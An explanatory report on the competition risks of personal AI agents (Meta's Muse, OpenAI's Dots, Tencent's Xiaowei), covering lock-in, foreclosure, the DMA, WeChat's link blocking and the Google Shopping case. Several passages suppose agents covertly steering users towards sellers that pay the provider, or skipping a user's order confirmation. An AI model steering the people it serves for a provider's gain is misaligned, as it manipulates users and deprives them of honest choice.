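# Risks of a single AI agent mediating most of a person's transactions

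## What it means for one AI agent to handle a person's transactions

A personal agent is an AI system that carries out tasks such as buying, booking and messaging for a user across several services. The provider is the company that runs the agent and sets its rules. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues), an economics chapter on how such software may change markets, defines AI agents more broadly, as autonomous systems that perceive, reason and act in digital environments to achieve goals for whoever deploys them. Until recently, agents were mostly for enthusiasts. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) dates the change to the middle of 2026. Since then, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released agents for the general public.

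If one agent handled most of a person's purchases, bookings and messages, its provider would stand between that person and nearly every business they deal with. The provider could then influence which sellers the person sees, what they choose and how hard it is to leave. Before such products existed, CERRE's *AI Agents and Ecosystems Contestability* (2024), a paper from a Brussels think tank on regulation, described agents that would replace the device, the app and the search engine as the user's single point of access to digital services.

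Existing services do parts of this job. A shop sells its own range or hosts other sellers on its site, and a customer who dislikes the offer can go elsewhere. A search engine returns links, but the user visits the sites, compares the options and pays. A chatbot can recommend a washing machine, but the user still has to buy it. The most similar service is the super-app, a single app through which people message, pay and use many other companies' services. China's WeChat is the standard example. Even in a super-app, the user has to open and navigate each company's mini-program, a small app that runs inside the main one. A personal agent does this for the user, who may never see the shop.

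It also matters whose agent it is. Shahidi and colleagues contrast a "bring-your-own" agent, which carries the user's instructions from site to site, with a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a shop or platform lends to its visitors as a bowling alley lends shoes. The borrowed agent is convenient and fits the site well, but it may steer outcomes towards the platform's interests, and the user can't take it to other sites. The agents that Meta and OpenAI offer look like bring-your-own agents when they visit a retailer's website, but they still belong to companies with their own interests.

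### The agents on offer in late 2026

Meta launched its agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026. Six weeks later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set one up (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). A quarter of them, or about 2.5 million people, used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was more than $200. These are a chief executive's figures from an earnings call, and people who set up an agent don't necessarily let it handle most of their transactions, but the figures do show that people will let an agent spend real money.

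OpenAI's agents, called Dots, work inside ChatGPT. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe them as "always-on agents" that have their own cloud computer and keep working between conversations. OpenAI released them on 29 September to subscribers on its Pro plans, which start at $100 a month. On 2 December it extended them to the $20 Plus plan and to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). There is only a rough upper limit for the number of people who use Dots. ChatGPT had nearly 100 million paying users at the end of September (Inquisitr, *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users*, 2026), and some of those pay for a cheaper plan that does not include Dots. The figure of 1.2 billion weekly users covers everyone who opens ChatGPT, so it is a poor measure of how many people delegate tasks to an agent.

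Google builds its agent on Gemini, and Microsoft builds its agent on Copilot. Usage figures comparable to Meta's are hard to find for either, so their reach is easier to judge from the products around them. Colville counts 29 Google products that feed data to the company's assistant, promote it, or could do so, including Android, Gmail, Maps and Google Pay. The count for Microsoft is 18, including Windows and Outlook. xAI sells an agent called Grok Bot, and a startup, Instinct, offers one that competes with Muse and Dots.

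### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose a washing machine breaks down and its owner leaves the replacement to an agent. Meta's and OpenAI's product descriptions show roughly how the agent would handle the job, but these are the companies' own accounts of how their agents should behave, which are weaker evidence than outside tests.

The owner begins by asking for a front-loading washer under $700, installed by Friday. Shahidi and colleagues point out that people cannot fully specify their preferences, and that an agent can misread even those they do specify. The agent has to fill the gaps, such as preferences about noise or running costs, and the provider's training and instructions determine how it fills them. The owner sees the agent's questions but not the assumptions it makes without asking. Sometimes the agent will start the process itself. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing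 dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a TV its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. This is useful, but it also gives the provider some say over when a person starts to think about a purchase.

Next the agent reads what it can about the owner. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that a dot starts with context from ChatGPT's memory and draws on whatever apps the user has connected, so it might find the old machine's receipt in the mailbox and a free morning in the calendar. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes similar controls. Users choose which apps Muse connects to and whether it may send mail or only read it, and they can tell it to forget things. Meta also promises that it does not share Muse conversations with its advertising systems. The owner can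 therefore see and change the permissions, but it is much harder to see which remembered fact affected the result, for instance whether the agent looked for more expensive machines because it had access to a payslip.

To find sellers, the agent can use screen automation, operating shop websites in a browser as a person would by reading the screen and simulating taps and typing. Or it can query a shop's systems directly through a shared technical standard. *AI Agents Want to Shop for You* (LaMontagne) describes one such standard, the Model Context Protocol, which lets an agent reach many databases through one interface. The provider decides which standards and partners to support, but sellers can refuse entry. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) notes that some retailers and service providers already ban agents. The owner can check where the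 agent went, although a record of visits leaves out the shops it never tried. Meta promises a complete audit trail for Muse, and *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI is adding a view in which users can monitor, stop or redirect a dot's work.

The agent then cuts perhaps two hundred machines down to three. The provider has the most power at this step, and the owner sees the least of what happens. Bob Hedges, a former chief data officer at Visa whom LaMontagne interviewed, argues that unless providers have to disclose what influences their recommendations, they can take money for product placement without the user knowing. The owner may well still make the final choice among the three, but the reasons for preferring one machine over another come from the same system that discarded the rest.

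Payment is the best-guarded step. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a wallet that never shows the agent the user's card details and requires a security check for every purchase. The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with a fingerprint or a face scan. Muse pays through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe, which generates a card number that works once. LaMontagne describes a more general scheme, the Agent Payments Protocol, in which digitally signed "mandates" record what the agent may do at the intent, cart and payment stages. The user can revoke these mandates. These measures protect the owner against a stolen card or a machine they never asked for, but not against a mediocre machine that looked best because the shortlist was skewed. The approval step may also shrink over time, since Steele reports that OpenAI aims to give agents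 more control over purchases.

After the sale, someone has to arrange delivery and get the old machine taken away. Muse can write to the seller, but it asks the user before sending an email. The user can read the exchange, while the seller deals with an agent and may lose direct contact with the customer. Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, said on the earnings call that adoption "will likely be uneven" among businesses that worry about this.

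If the machine arrives dented, the owner has some cover. Link insures Muse purchases against damage and guarantees returns on eligible items, and OpenAI says its wallet preserves existing card protections for eligible disputes. It is less clear who bears the loss when the agent itself makes an error, such as ordering a machine too wide for the gap. Banks, merchants and payment networks have rules for assigning losses, but according to Hedges they are still negotiating whether and how those rules should apply to agents. Once the return is settled, the agent holds the receipt, the warranty terms and the correspondence, which makes the next purchase easier to leave to this agent than to any other.

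### What the user gains

People are glad to hand over most of this work. An agent can ask many sellers for quotes at once, watch prices for weeks and chase a refund that its user would have given up on. Shahidi and colleagues expect the larger effect to come from tasks that people would otherwise never attempt because the effort outweighs the likely saving. They also expect agents to help most where one side of a deal has far more experience than the other. They give the example of buying a home, which most people do about once a decade, while the professionals they deal with handle sales daily. The same imbalance exists in smaller purchases, such as washing machines.

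Agents may also protect their users from the many sellers that profit from customers' predictable mistakes. Shahidi and colleagues cite research on phone contracts, where people often pick a plan that suits their usage badly and the phone company earns more. An agent that calculates the cost from past bills would not make that mistake, and a countdown timer or a flattering photograph should have less effect on it. If enough buyers used such agents, firms would have more reason to improve their products instead of their sales tricks.

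These arguments come from economic theory, and Shahidi and colleagues (one of whom works for Amazon) treat the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question. They note that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it largely didn't. Firms may respond to capable agents by hiding true prices in more elaborate ways. Evidence from users is still mostly anecdotal. Ortiz, a technology reporter who had been sceptical of agents, set up a dot on a whim and found that its unprompted observations "honestly amazed" her. Even Colville, who writes about the danger of monopoly, calls the vision of a universal assistant compelling.

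### How the three risks feed one another

Concentration means that a few providers handle most transactions. Lock-in means that switching providers would be harder on the user than staying with a worse service. Manipulation in purchases is mostly steering, which means directing the user towards the option that benefits the provider or a paying seller. Each of these would be tolerable without the other two. For example, a user whose agent steers them can leave if switching is easy and another provider is available.

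Suppose the agent in the washing-machine example begins to favour sellers that pay. Its owner half notices and thinks about switching. But this agent already has the width of the gap in the kitchen, the family's allergies and several years of receipts, and a new one would have to collect all of it. So the owner stays, and the provider can steer purchases a little more before people leave. Because people stay, rival providers struggle to attract users and some close, which leaves fewer agents to switch to. The surviving provider can then demand more from sellers, since a seller that refuses loses access to more buyers.

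Money from sellers can also strengthen lock-in, because it can pay for an agent that is free to users, which a smaller rival would find hard to match. Meta already plans something similar. Muse is free for most uses, and Zuckerberg has said that businesses will pay a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. Such a fee need not distort anything, particularly if every seller pays the same rate, but it does give Meta a stake in which purchases go through. Steering can also add to lock-in directly, when an agent sends users to the provider's own mail, payment or shopping services and so gives them more to move if they later switch.

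Colville takes the argument furthest and predicts excessive commissions, prices tailored to each buyer using surveillance data, and an economy in which sellers pay to be seen. The companies providing the agents would also shape the news that people receive and could gain power over access to essential services. Colville thinks commercial pressure will "almost certainly" push a dominant provider towards such harms, and bases this confidence on how older platforms have behaved. But no agent yet has the dominance that the argument assumes, and the market does not look like a monopoly, since six large companies entered it within a few months of one another.

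Whether the competition lasts depends largely on cost. Shahidi and colleagues note that anyone can copy software almost for free, which should make agents plentiful and weaken their providers' pricing power. But they add that the price of a good agent rises if better results need more computing. Evidence from late 2026 supports this. Meta spent almost $35 billion on capital investment in the third quarter, driven by AI servers and data centres, and OpenAI at first limited Dots to its more expensive plans because they needed so much computing. Few firms can afford such costs, though they may fall. OpenAI told reporters that, on harder everyday tasks, its newer GPT-6.2 Sol model costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra, which powered Dots at launch. If costs keep falling at that rate, users' accumulated data will protect the large providers more than the expense of running an agent does.

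### Agents shut out, and agents that shut others out

Foreclosure means shutting a competitor or seller out of the customers or inputs it needs. *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?* (Bostoen and Krämer, 2025) distinguishes two ways this could happen with agents. In foreclosure *of* agents, a company that controls an important platform keeps rival agents out. For example, the maker of a phone's operating system might install its own agent and deny others the access they need to read a message or open an app. In foreclosure *by* agents, businesses need a powerful agent to reach customers, and a seller of good washing machines could lose its customers because the agent never lists its machines. The agent's provider would then be a gatekeeper, a firm that controls an important route between businesses and users.

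Remedies for the two problems can conflict. Forcing phone makers and shops to admit outside agents gives users more choice of agent and weakens today's gatekeepers, a prospect stressed in the 2024 CERRE paper. But it also helps the most popular agent become a gatekeeper. Several companies both own platforms and offer agents. Google owns Android and offers an agent that runs on it, and Meta owns WhatsApp and offers Muse. A rule that opens Android to rivals could strengthen Meta's position as an agent provider while weakening Google's as a platform owner.

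The EU's main instrument here is the Digital Markets Act (DMA), adopted in 2022. Ordinary competition law works case by case, after the event. The European Commission has to define a market, show that a firm dominates it and prove that particular conduct was an abuse, which can take years. The DMA instead lists types of core platform service, including operating systems, search engines and virtual assistants. Once the Commission designates a firm as a gatekeeper for such a service, mainly because of its size, a set of duties applies without any finding of abuse. For example, the gatekeeper must let users change default settings and remove pre-installed apps, and must not favour its own products over rivals' in rankings (self-preferencing). Operating systems must also let other companies' services work with their functions and data (interoperability). This approach is faster, which matters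 because users may settle on an agent within months. Critics object that the duties bind a firm even where its conduct would have done no harm, and that legislators had to guess which services would matter.

Bostoen and Krämer find the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) surprisingly well suited to the near-term danger that operating systems shut agents out, because its rules on interoperability, defaults and uninstallation already bind the large phone platforms. They are less sure how well it suits agents that become gatekeepers themselves. Its category of virtual assistant, written with voice assistants in mind, could plausibly cover an agent such as Muse, and they would use it in the short term while the EU prepares clearer legislation. One difficulty is identifying an agent's business users, whose number counts towards designation as a gatekeeper. Retailers that sign up to sell through an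 agent are easy to count, but an agent can also use a shop's website like any other visitor, in which case the shop has no agreement with the agent's provider and may not know the agent was there.

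## WeChat, a super-app that is adding its own agent

WeChat, owned by the Chinese company Tencent, already sits between many people in China and most of the businesses they deal with. WeChat and Weixin, its version for mainland China, had a combined 1,449 million monthly users on 30 September 2026, according to 腾讯控股's *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月及九个月业绩公布* (2026), the company's third-quarter results. 连线Insight's *AI生态之战打响* (2026), a Chinese business analysis, quotes an estimate from the brokerage CLSA that there are more than 4 million mini-programs. Since June 2026 Tencent has been testing an agent called Xiaowei, which can operate these mini-programs for the user. Xiaowei starts inside an app that sellers already depend on, while most agents start with few sellers and have to find more.

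### How messaging, payment and mini-programs fit together

Tencent launched WeChat in January 2011 as a messaging app. People joined because their friends had, and soon families, school classes and offices kept their group chats there. Tencent added payment in 2013. At Chinese New Year in 2014, users could follow the holiday custom of giving cash in "red envelopes" by sending money inside a chat. Anyone who wanted to take the money out had to link a bank card, so each gift could lead another person to set up payment. Once enough customers could pay by phone, shops and street stalls had a reason to put up a WeChat Pay code.

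WeChat launched mini-programs in January 2017. They need no installation, can identify the user through the WeChat account, and take payment through WeChat Pay. A restaurant could offer online ordering without persuading anyone to download its app or type in a card number.

Someone who moves to another messenger leaves their contacts behind, so the new app is not much use to them. If they keep WeChat just for messages, they still have a working wallet on their phone and little reason to set up another. The wallet makes mini-programs the easiest way to order, so shops have a reason to build them, and those shops then send their customers back to WeChat. A determined user could replace the payment part with Alipay, which belongs to Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group, works in most of the same shops and has its own mini-programs. But Alipay never built a comparable network of friends and colleagues,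 and WeChat's network is probably the main reason people stay.

Many small businesses did well out of the arrangement. *这次，微信赌上了一切* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, explains that WeChat scattered its traffic across chats, search, articles, videos and QR codes, so a small developer with a good product could find users without a place on any central list. The broker CLSA thinks a competitor would need at least ten years to copy the whole system. Nobody can test that judgement, but it suggests how far ahead investors think Tencent is.

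### What a suspended user loses

Account suspensions in October 2022 showed how much people can lose when they have to leave WeChat. On 13 October, a protester on Sitong Bridge in Beijing hung banners attacking Xi Jinping and the zero-Covid policy. WeChat then suspended accounts that had shared pictures of the protest, many of them permanently. Users lost years of contacts, their work groups, and access to other services that they reached through the account. Journalists, including Zeyi Yang of MIT Technology Review, described users going to Weibo, a public social network, to beg Tencent's customer service for their accounts back. Some posted handwritten apologies there.

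Tencent generally lets suspended users withdraw the money in their wallets, and they can try to start again with a new account. But the new account has no contacts and isn't in the old group chats. These stories show how much a person can lose at once through one company's decision, but they come from people who were willing to complain in public, so they can't be used to estimate how common suspension is or how long people usually go without an account.

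In August 2020 President Trump ordered a ban on transactions with WeChat, and a group of users sued. U.S. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler blocked the ban that September, finding that WeChat was effectively the only means of communication for many people in the Chinese-speaking community. Free messengers that took a minute to install were no substitute, because the people the users wanted to reach were on WeChat.

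The Beijing suspensions were political, and Chinese law makes platforms police what users post. A provider elsewhere is more likely to suspend someone over suspected fraud or by mistake. The damage depends less on the reason than on how many things the user needs the account for, and an agent adds more. Xiaowei runs inside WeChat, so a suspended user would presumably lose the agent and everything it had been doing for them.

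### The links that would not open

Tencent also decided which outside services could reach WeChat's users. From 2013, links to Taobao, Alibaba's marketplace, did not open in WeChat chats. Taobao worked around this with a string of characters that users copied from the chat and pasted into the Taobao app. Alibaba also kept WeChat Pay out of Taobao. WeChat later restricted links to Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, and in February 2021 Douyin sued Tencent for abusing its market position.

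Tencent defended its restrictions as protection against spam, security risks and misuse of personal data. This was partly justified, since sellers had flooded group chats with links that offered discounts for sharing. But links to JD.com and Pinduoduo, two shopping companies in which Tencent held stakes, worked well inside WeChat. The policy therefore looks at least partly like foreclosure, in this case keeping a rival's shops away from their customers.

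China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which regulates internet companies, began a campaign against such practices in July 2021. At a meeting on 9 September, it told Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance and others to stop blocking one another's links by 17 September. A few days later, a spokesman, Zhao Zhiguo, said that restricting links without a proper reason harmed users and disrupted the market. As under the DMA, the ministry did not have to prove an abuse first, but it instructed named companies instead of publishing a list of duties.

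WeChat partly met the deadline. On 17 September it began letting users open outside links in one-to-one chats, and in late November it began testing shopping links in group chats. Alibaba added WeChat Pay to several of its smaller apps that autumn, including the food delivery service Ele.me. Taobao did not accept WeChat Pay from all users until September 2024.

A Taobao link from a friend now opens in WeChat, which is an improvement on copying a string of characters. But it opens as a web page in WeChat's own browser, and the buyer may still have to log in or switch to the Taobao app to pay. A mini-program that already has the buyer's identity and wallet is still more convenient. Within days, the order ended WeChat's outright refusal to open such links, but it did not change WeChat's design or its right to refuse a link for a "proper reason".

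### The Doubao phone

On 1 December 2025, ByteDance, the owner of Douyin, released a preview of an assistant built into the Nubia M153, a phone it had developed with the manufacturer ZTE. The assistant used Doubao, ByteDance's AI system, and worked by screen automation. A user could ask it to compare the price of an item in several shopping apps, and it would open each app and find the product. It had permission from the phone's system and asked for the user's permission, but it didn't have permission from the companies that run the apps.

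Within two days, users reported that WeChat had logged them out or warned them of an abnormal login environment. WeChat told Chinese media that it had taken no special measures against the phone, and that the assistant had probably set off its existing security controls. Users also reported blocks or warnings from Taobao, Alipay and several banks' apps. On 3 December ByteDance disabled the assistant's ability to operate WeChat. Two days later it announced limits on using the assistant in financial apps and some games, and on using it to collect the rewards that apps give for activity.

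The security argument is worth considering because software that can read any screen and press any button can also read a bank balance and send money. A bank's fraud controls cannot easily distinguish a helpful assistant from a thief with remote access. ByteDance responded that its assistant did not store screen contents in the cloud and handed control back to the user for sensitive steps such as payment. But according to Chinese press reports, Tencent's chief executive, Pony Ma, told staff in January 2026 that sending recordings of users' screens to the cloud was extremely unsafe and irresponsible.

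Tencent also had a commercial reason to object. An assistant that compares prices across every app on the phone takes over work that Tencent would like WeChat to do. The assistant on a rival's phone would choose which app to use, and WeChat would be one option among several. Either motive could explain the blocked login, so the episode doesn't show which mattered more. It does show that the owner of a popular app can stop an agent even when the customer has bought the phone, owns the account and wants the agent to use it. A similar conflict over agents on shopping websites has since reached American courts.

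### A small opening for other assistants

Six months later, WeChat gave phone makers limited access. *WeChat to take commands from AI assistants in major shift for Tencent* (Chang, 2026) describes a feature that lets a phone's built-in assistant send messages and start voice or video calls in WeChat. Tencent worked on it with Huawei, Honor, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo. Honor users got it first, through the company's assistant, Yoyo. Apple's Siri could already send WeChat messages, but Tencent had blocked outside assistants from deeper access to the app.

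The new feature is useful and probably safer than screen automation, because WeChat can identify which assistant is making a request and what it is requesting. It is also too narrow to threaten WeChat's position, since it lets an assistant do things like send "I'm running late" to a friend. Letting an assistant search the mini-programs, order dinner and pay might threaten that position, but Chang does not report that WeChat allows this, and ByteDance is not among the partners named. Meta faced a related question when makers of rival assistants wanted to reach people on WhatsApp.

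The first reports of Tencent's own agent appeared in the same week, on 2 June. The company's shares rose by 10.5% that day, adding about HK$415 billion to its market value. For comparison, Tencent's revenue for the third quarter was 207 billion yuan. Investors evidently expected the agent to make money, although Tencent had not yet released it to anyone.

### Xiaowei's slow release

WeChat began testing its agent with some users on 20 June. According to *微信“小微”来了！数百万个小程序有了AI“总控台* (2026), a report by the news agency 财联社, the agent took spoken or typed instructions and could send messages, make calls, change settings, and open mini-programs to book a hospital appointment or buy a coffee. WeChat Pay had introduced a card designed for payments by AI agents three days before the test, and Alipay had begun testing its own agent, Abao, on 16 June.

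About a million people, most of them mini-program developers, took part in the Xiaowei test at first, according to one blogger's account in 财经故事荟's *腾讯不当“AI老登”，微信Agent能否炸场？* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *WeChat begins testing Xiaowei as Tencent eyes a Q3 AI rollout* that Tencent was then aiming for a full release in the third quarter. Tencent missed that target. In late October, the main entrance to Xiaowei on the home screen was still limited to test users, although WeChat had added others in chats, search, articles and videos.

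On 18 November Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that Xiaowei had 30 million daily users and that the company was still adding testers. *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026), a blogger's notes on the earnings call, puts this at about 2% of WeChat's monthly users. It is also twelve times Muse's daily figure from October, and Tencent reached it without asking anyone to install an app. The two figures measure different things, though. Xiaowei has more than 30 entry points, and many people may be using it to summarise an article, so the 30 million is a poor guide to how many purchases it handles.

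Lau agreed that Xiaowei was weaker than Muse and said this was deliberate. Tencent wants an assistant cheap enough to offer all 1.4 billion users, and plans to improve it as computing becomes more efficient. Xiaowei runs mainly on WeLM, a relatively small language model that the WeChat team built, and passes some questions to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Lau expects it to match Muse within a year or 18 months. He also expects that running Xiaowei for every WeChat user would cost less per quarter than Tencent's separate chatbot, Yuanbao, did in early 2026.

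This bears on the earlier question of whether high running costs will keep the number of agents small. Tencent's approach is to distribute a cheap model very widely. A startup might build a comparable model, but it couldn't distribute it as widely.

### Two ways for a mini-program to connect

Xiaowei can book a taxi only if a taxi company's mini-program lets it. On 8 June WeChat published guidelines that offer developers two ways to connect, and a developer can use both. The most detailed account of these is 钛媒体's *小微灰度的第130天*, from October. It carries a notice that AI generated the text, so its predictions deserve less trust than its quotations from WeChat's guidelines. 连线Insight describes the same two ways to connect.

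In the automatic mode, the developer only has to tick a box. At the mini-program's next review, WeChat reads its source code to work out how the pages fit together, and Xiaowei then operates them much as a customer would. The developer gives up any say over how Xiaowei interprets the mini-program, how it presents the service to the user, or which company it tries first when several could do the job.

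The development mode takes substantial work. The developer splits the business into small functions, which the guidelines call atomic interfaces. A coffee chain might have one to find a branch, one to find a drink and one to place the order. Small on-screen cards, called atomic components, show the results to the user. The developer also writes a manual, called a SKILL, that explains which function comes first and where each piece of information comes from.

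The rules for this manual are meant to keep the AI from having to guess. A function that orders a drink must receive the drink's ID number, because the model might match a spoken name to the wrong product. Each function must also return a message that states first what has happened and then what to do next. If the message contains only an instruction, such as "show the card", the AI may skip the step where the user confirms the order, so a customer's chance to refuse can depend on how a café's programmer worded the message.

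WeChat then scores the result on service delivery, interaction, technical performance and coverage of different situations. A mini-program needs at least 80 points on each of the first three and 60 on the last before Xiaowei may call it. According to the guidelines, WeChat's AI cannot recommend or call a mini-program that has not connected, and connecting gives a mini-program only a "chance" of being recommended.

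This rule may be benign. Xiaowei can't operate a service it can't interpret, and there are good reasons to ask for a company's consent first, which the Doubao phone didn't do. People can also still open an unconnected mini-program by hand, so the harm from the rule depends on how many of them stop doing so. A café could ignore Xiaowei if only 2% of WeChat's users ordered through it, but if half did, the café would have to accept whatever terms Tencent set or lose those customers.

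Even willing developers could not get far by late October, because WeChat was not yet accepting development-mode work for review and its scoring tool was down for an upgrade. But the travel company Ctrip had connected in April, two months before the guidelines appeared, and JD.com, Meituan, Didi and KFC were among the first partners announced in June. 钛媒体 infers from the dates that these larger companies used a separate route built together with WeChat. If so, they did not have to wait for the process that small businesses depend on.

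The work also ties developers to WeChat. WeChat's interfaces build on the shared Model Context Protocol, but it added its own layer, saying that mini-programs differ too much from web services for the standard version to fit. A manual written for Xiaowei therefore works only in WeChat, and a company that also wants to serve Alipay's agent may have to write another.

After a day with the test version in June, the same blogger, 卫夕指北, found that Xiaowei's automatic mode did many tasks by reading the screen (*微信6年来最大改版*). Reading the screen is close to the technique that got ByteDance's assistant logged out of WeChat six months earlier. To book a cinema ticket, the reviewer still had to open the mini-program and finish the last step by hand. Tencent's managers say an operating system should stay neutral and not take over an app's functions without consent, according to 虎嗅网's edition of the review,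 *微信6年来最大改版* (2026). That principle is fair, but Tencent decides whether to give consent for everything inside WeChat.

### Ranking, fees and regulators

When someone asks for a coffee and forty connected cafés could supply it, Xiaowei has to choose among them. WeChat has published the scores a mini-program needs to qualify, but as of late October it had not published how Xiaowei ranks the ones that qualify. A café can therefore find out that it scored 85 for service delivery without knowing why a competitor gets the orders.

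Developers were also asking how they would know when Xiaowei had brought them a customer, and what would happen to their advertising income. In the automatic mode, a user can finish a task without seeing any of the mini-program's pages or the adverts on them. A small developer that depends on advertising could therefore earn less even if Xiaowei increased the use of its mini-program.

The ranking matters more because Tencent has its own interests. It said in its third-quarter results that it is linking Xiaowei more closely with mini-programs and with WeChat's own shopping service, a set of stores that merchants run inside WeChat. Xiaowei was already showing links to products in those stores in June, as 虎嗅网 noted. Favouring those stores over, say, JD.com's mini-program would be self-preferencing. There is no evidence that Xiaowei does this, but JD.com would find it hard to tell because the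 ranking rules are unpublished.

On the November call, Lau said a future source of income would be charging merchants and service providers for matching their agents with the user's. 卫夕指北 interprets this as a commission that WeChat would collect each time Xiaowei sends an order to Meituan or the coffee chain Luckin. Lau also said that WeChat's services bring in several hundred billion yuan a year, that another 10% or 20% would be considerable, and that the effect should be clear within 6 to 12 months.

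Nobody yet knows what a reasonable fee would be, because there is no earlier case to go by. 钛媒体's *七天加满“AI朋友圈”，微信智能体还需迈过三道坎* points out that a high fee would deter merchants from connecting and a low one would not cover the cost of computing. As with Meta's planned fee for Muse, it also matters whether every seller pays the same rate. If Tencent earned more from its own stores, it would have another reason to skew the ranking. 钛媒体's *微信 agent，到底能不能帮腾讯赚钱？* describes Xiaowei as a gamble between collecting a tax and staying neutral.

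Chinese regulators seem to have started with safety. 钛媒体 cites trade press reports that work has begun on a mandatory national standard for agents, which would require records of what an agent did, clear authorisation and traceability. These would help a user whose agent ordered the wrong thing, and a record of each step could later help to show bias. The reported requirements don't cover how an agent ranks sellers or what its provider may charge them, so for now Tencent decides both.

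### A menu and a choice

Xiaowei inherits much of WeChat's hold on its users because it starts with their accounts, their wallets and WeChat's sellers already in place. It may also gain its own network effect. TechNode's *WeChat is testing an “AI social” feature that lets two assistants talk* (2026) describes a September test of a feature that lets one person's Xiaowei contact a friend's. If friends start arranging dinner through their assistants, anyone who prefers another company's agent will be harder to include, just as anyone without WeChat is now.

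Without an agent, a super-app user who wants coffee opens Luckin, or searches and picks from several cafés. If the user asks Xiaowei for an iced americano, it can bring up a single café's mini-program at the confirmation page, with the order filled in. The user can still refuse, but has no list of rejected cafés to compare this one with. 钛媒体 adds that users may not even know which company served them, which would weaken brands that took years to build.

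A menu isn't neutral either. When mini-programs were new, Zhang Xiaolong, who leads WeChat, said WeChat would not build a store for them or sort, rank or recommend them. In October 2026 WeChat gave the mini-program page a new layout, with separate sections for games, short dramas, local services and AI services. Still, users can scroll past a recommendation, and competitors can see who is listed first.

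Some sellers could do better under an agent. A new café with a well-written manual might get orders that used to go to a chain with a big advertising budget, and 虎嗅网 describes an opportunity for small developers whom nobody could find before. Users who care which café they get can name it. Agents also compete with each other for now, since KFC has joined Xiaowei and tested a service on Qwen, Alibaba's rival assistant. As long as large sellers work with several agents, Tencent can't easily dictate terms to them. Small sellers may have less choice, because adding each agent takes more work.

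A remedy modelled on the 2021 order would deal with only part of this. It could give people more options by making WeChat admit more mini-programs to Xiaowei, or admit other companies' agents to WeChat. But in 2021 anyone could tap a Taobao link to check whether WeChat had complied. An outsider checking whether Xiaowei treats cafés fairly would have to send it the same request many times, from many accounts, and would still have to guess the reasons for its choices unless Tencent disclosed them.

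## Google Shopping and the rule against favouring one's own services

European regulators have worked on a problem like Xiaowei's ranking since November 2009, when Foundem, a small British price-comparison site, complained to the European Commission that Google was making it almost impossible to find. Google ran a competing price-comparison service as well as the search engine through which most people would have reached Foundem. The resulting case, Google Shopping, took fifteen years and led to the EU's general rule against self-preferencing. It concerned a page of search results, where a rival can see that it has dropped to page four, but an agent may return a single answer, which wouldn't show a rival where it ranked.

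### How Google moved its own service up

Google launched a price comparison service called Froogle in Europe in 2004, but it did badly. The Commission later quoted the line "Froogle simply doesn't work" from a 2006 internal Google document. In 2008 Google began showing its own comparison results in a box at or near the top of the search page, with pictures and prices. It eventually renamed the service Google Shopping.

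Rival comparison sites had to compete in the ordinary results below, where Google's algorithms demoted pages with little original content. Comparison sites have little of it because they list other companies' products. Google did not apply those algorithms to its own comparison service. The Commission found that even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, on page four of the results.

The ten ordinary results on Google's first page received about 95% of clicks, and the first result on page two received about 1%. Position itself affects clicks, since the same result lost about half of its clicks when it moved from first place to third. Better results also tend to rank higher, which could explain some of the gap between the pages.

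After the changes, traffic to Google's service grew 45-fold in the UK and 35-fold in Germany, but from a low base, because Froogle had so few visitors. The stronger evidence is that some rivals suddenly lost traffic after Google demoted them, by 85% in the UK and by up to 92% in Germany. These figures are for particular sites with sharp falls, not an industry average. Google argued that shoppers liked the box and that Amazon was the real competition. Amazon's growth may help explain why some sites never recovered, but it does not explain the sudden falls well.

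### What the courts required

The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in June 2017 for abusing its dominance in general search. The EU's General Court upheld the fine in 2021, and the Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal on 10 September 2024.

Google argued that the Commission was in effect ordering it to share a valuable asset, the top of its results page. Under a 1998 judgment on newspaper delivery, *Bronner*, a dominant company has to share an asset with competitors only if they cannot do business without it. The Court of Justice held that this condition did not apply. Google already admitted comparison sites to its results, so the dispute was about whether it did so on equal terms.

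Under the Court's ruling, a dominant company may favour its own products unless, in the circumstances, doing so departs from competition on the merits and is capable of restricting competition. In Google's case, the judges relied on the amount of traffic comparison sites got from Google, users' habit of clicking the first few results, and the sites' inability to replace the lost visitors from other sources.

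It would be hard to win such a case against a personal agent today, because a shop that Muse ignored could still reach buyers through search, marketplaces and advertising. If one agent later brought in most of the shop's orders, the case would look much more like Google Shopping, though by then the shop might already have lost its customers. The evidence about users' habits would also be stronger, because a user who is shown one option has no others to scroll to.

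### The auction

The Commission ordered equal treatment but let Google decide how to provide it. In September 2017 Google let rival comparison services bid for places in its shopping box. Google Shopping became a separate unit and had to bid too, but it paid its own parent company, so only rivals faced a real cost.

Rivals began to win places, but in November 2019 the competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, said their own sites were still getting little traffic. The design of the box helps to explain this. PPC Land's *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (2026), a trade-press account of the Commission's latest decision, reports that adverts linking to comparison sites fill an insignificant fraction of the places, and the rest link to retailers. Retailers can't bid directly and pay comparison services to bid for them, so the auction gave those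 services business even though it brought few shoppers back to their sites.

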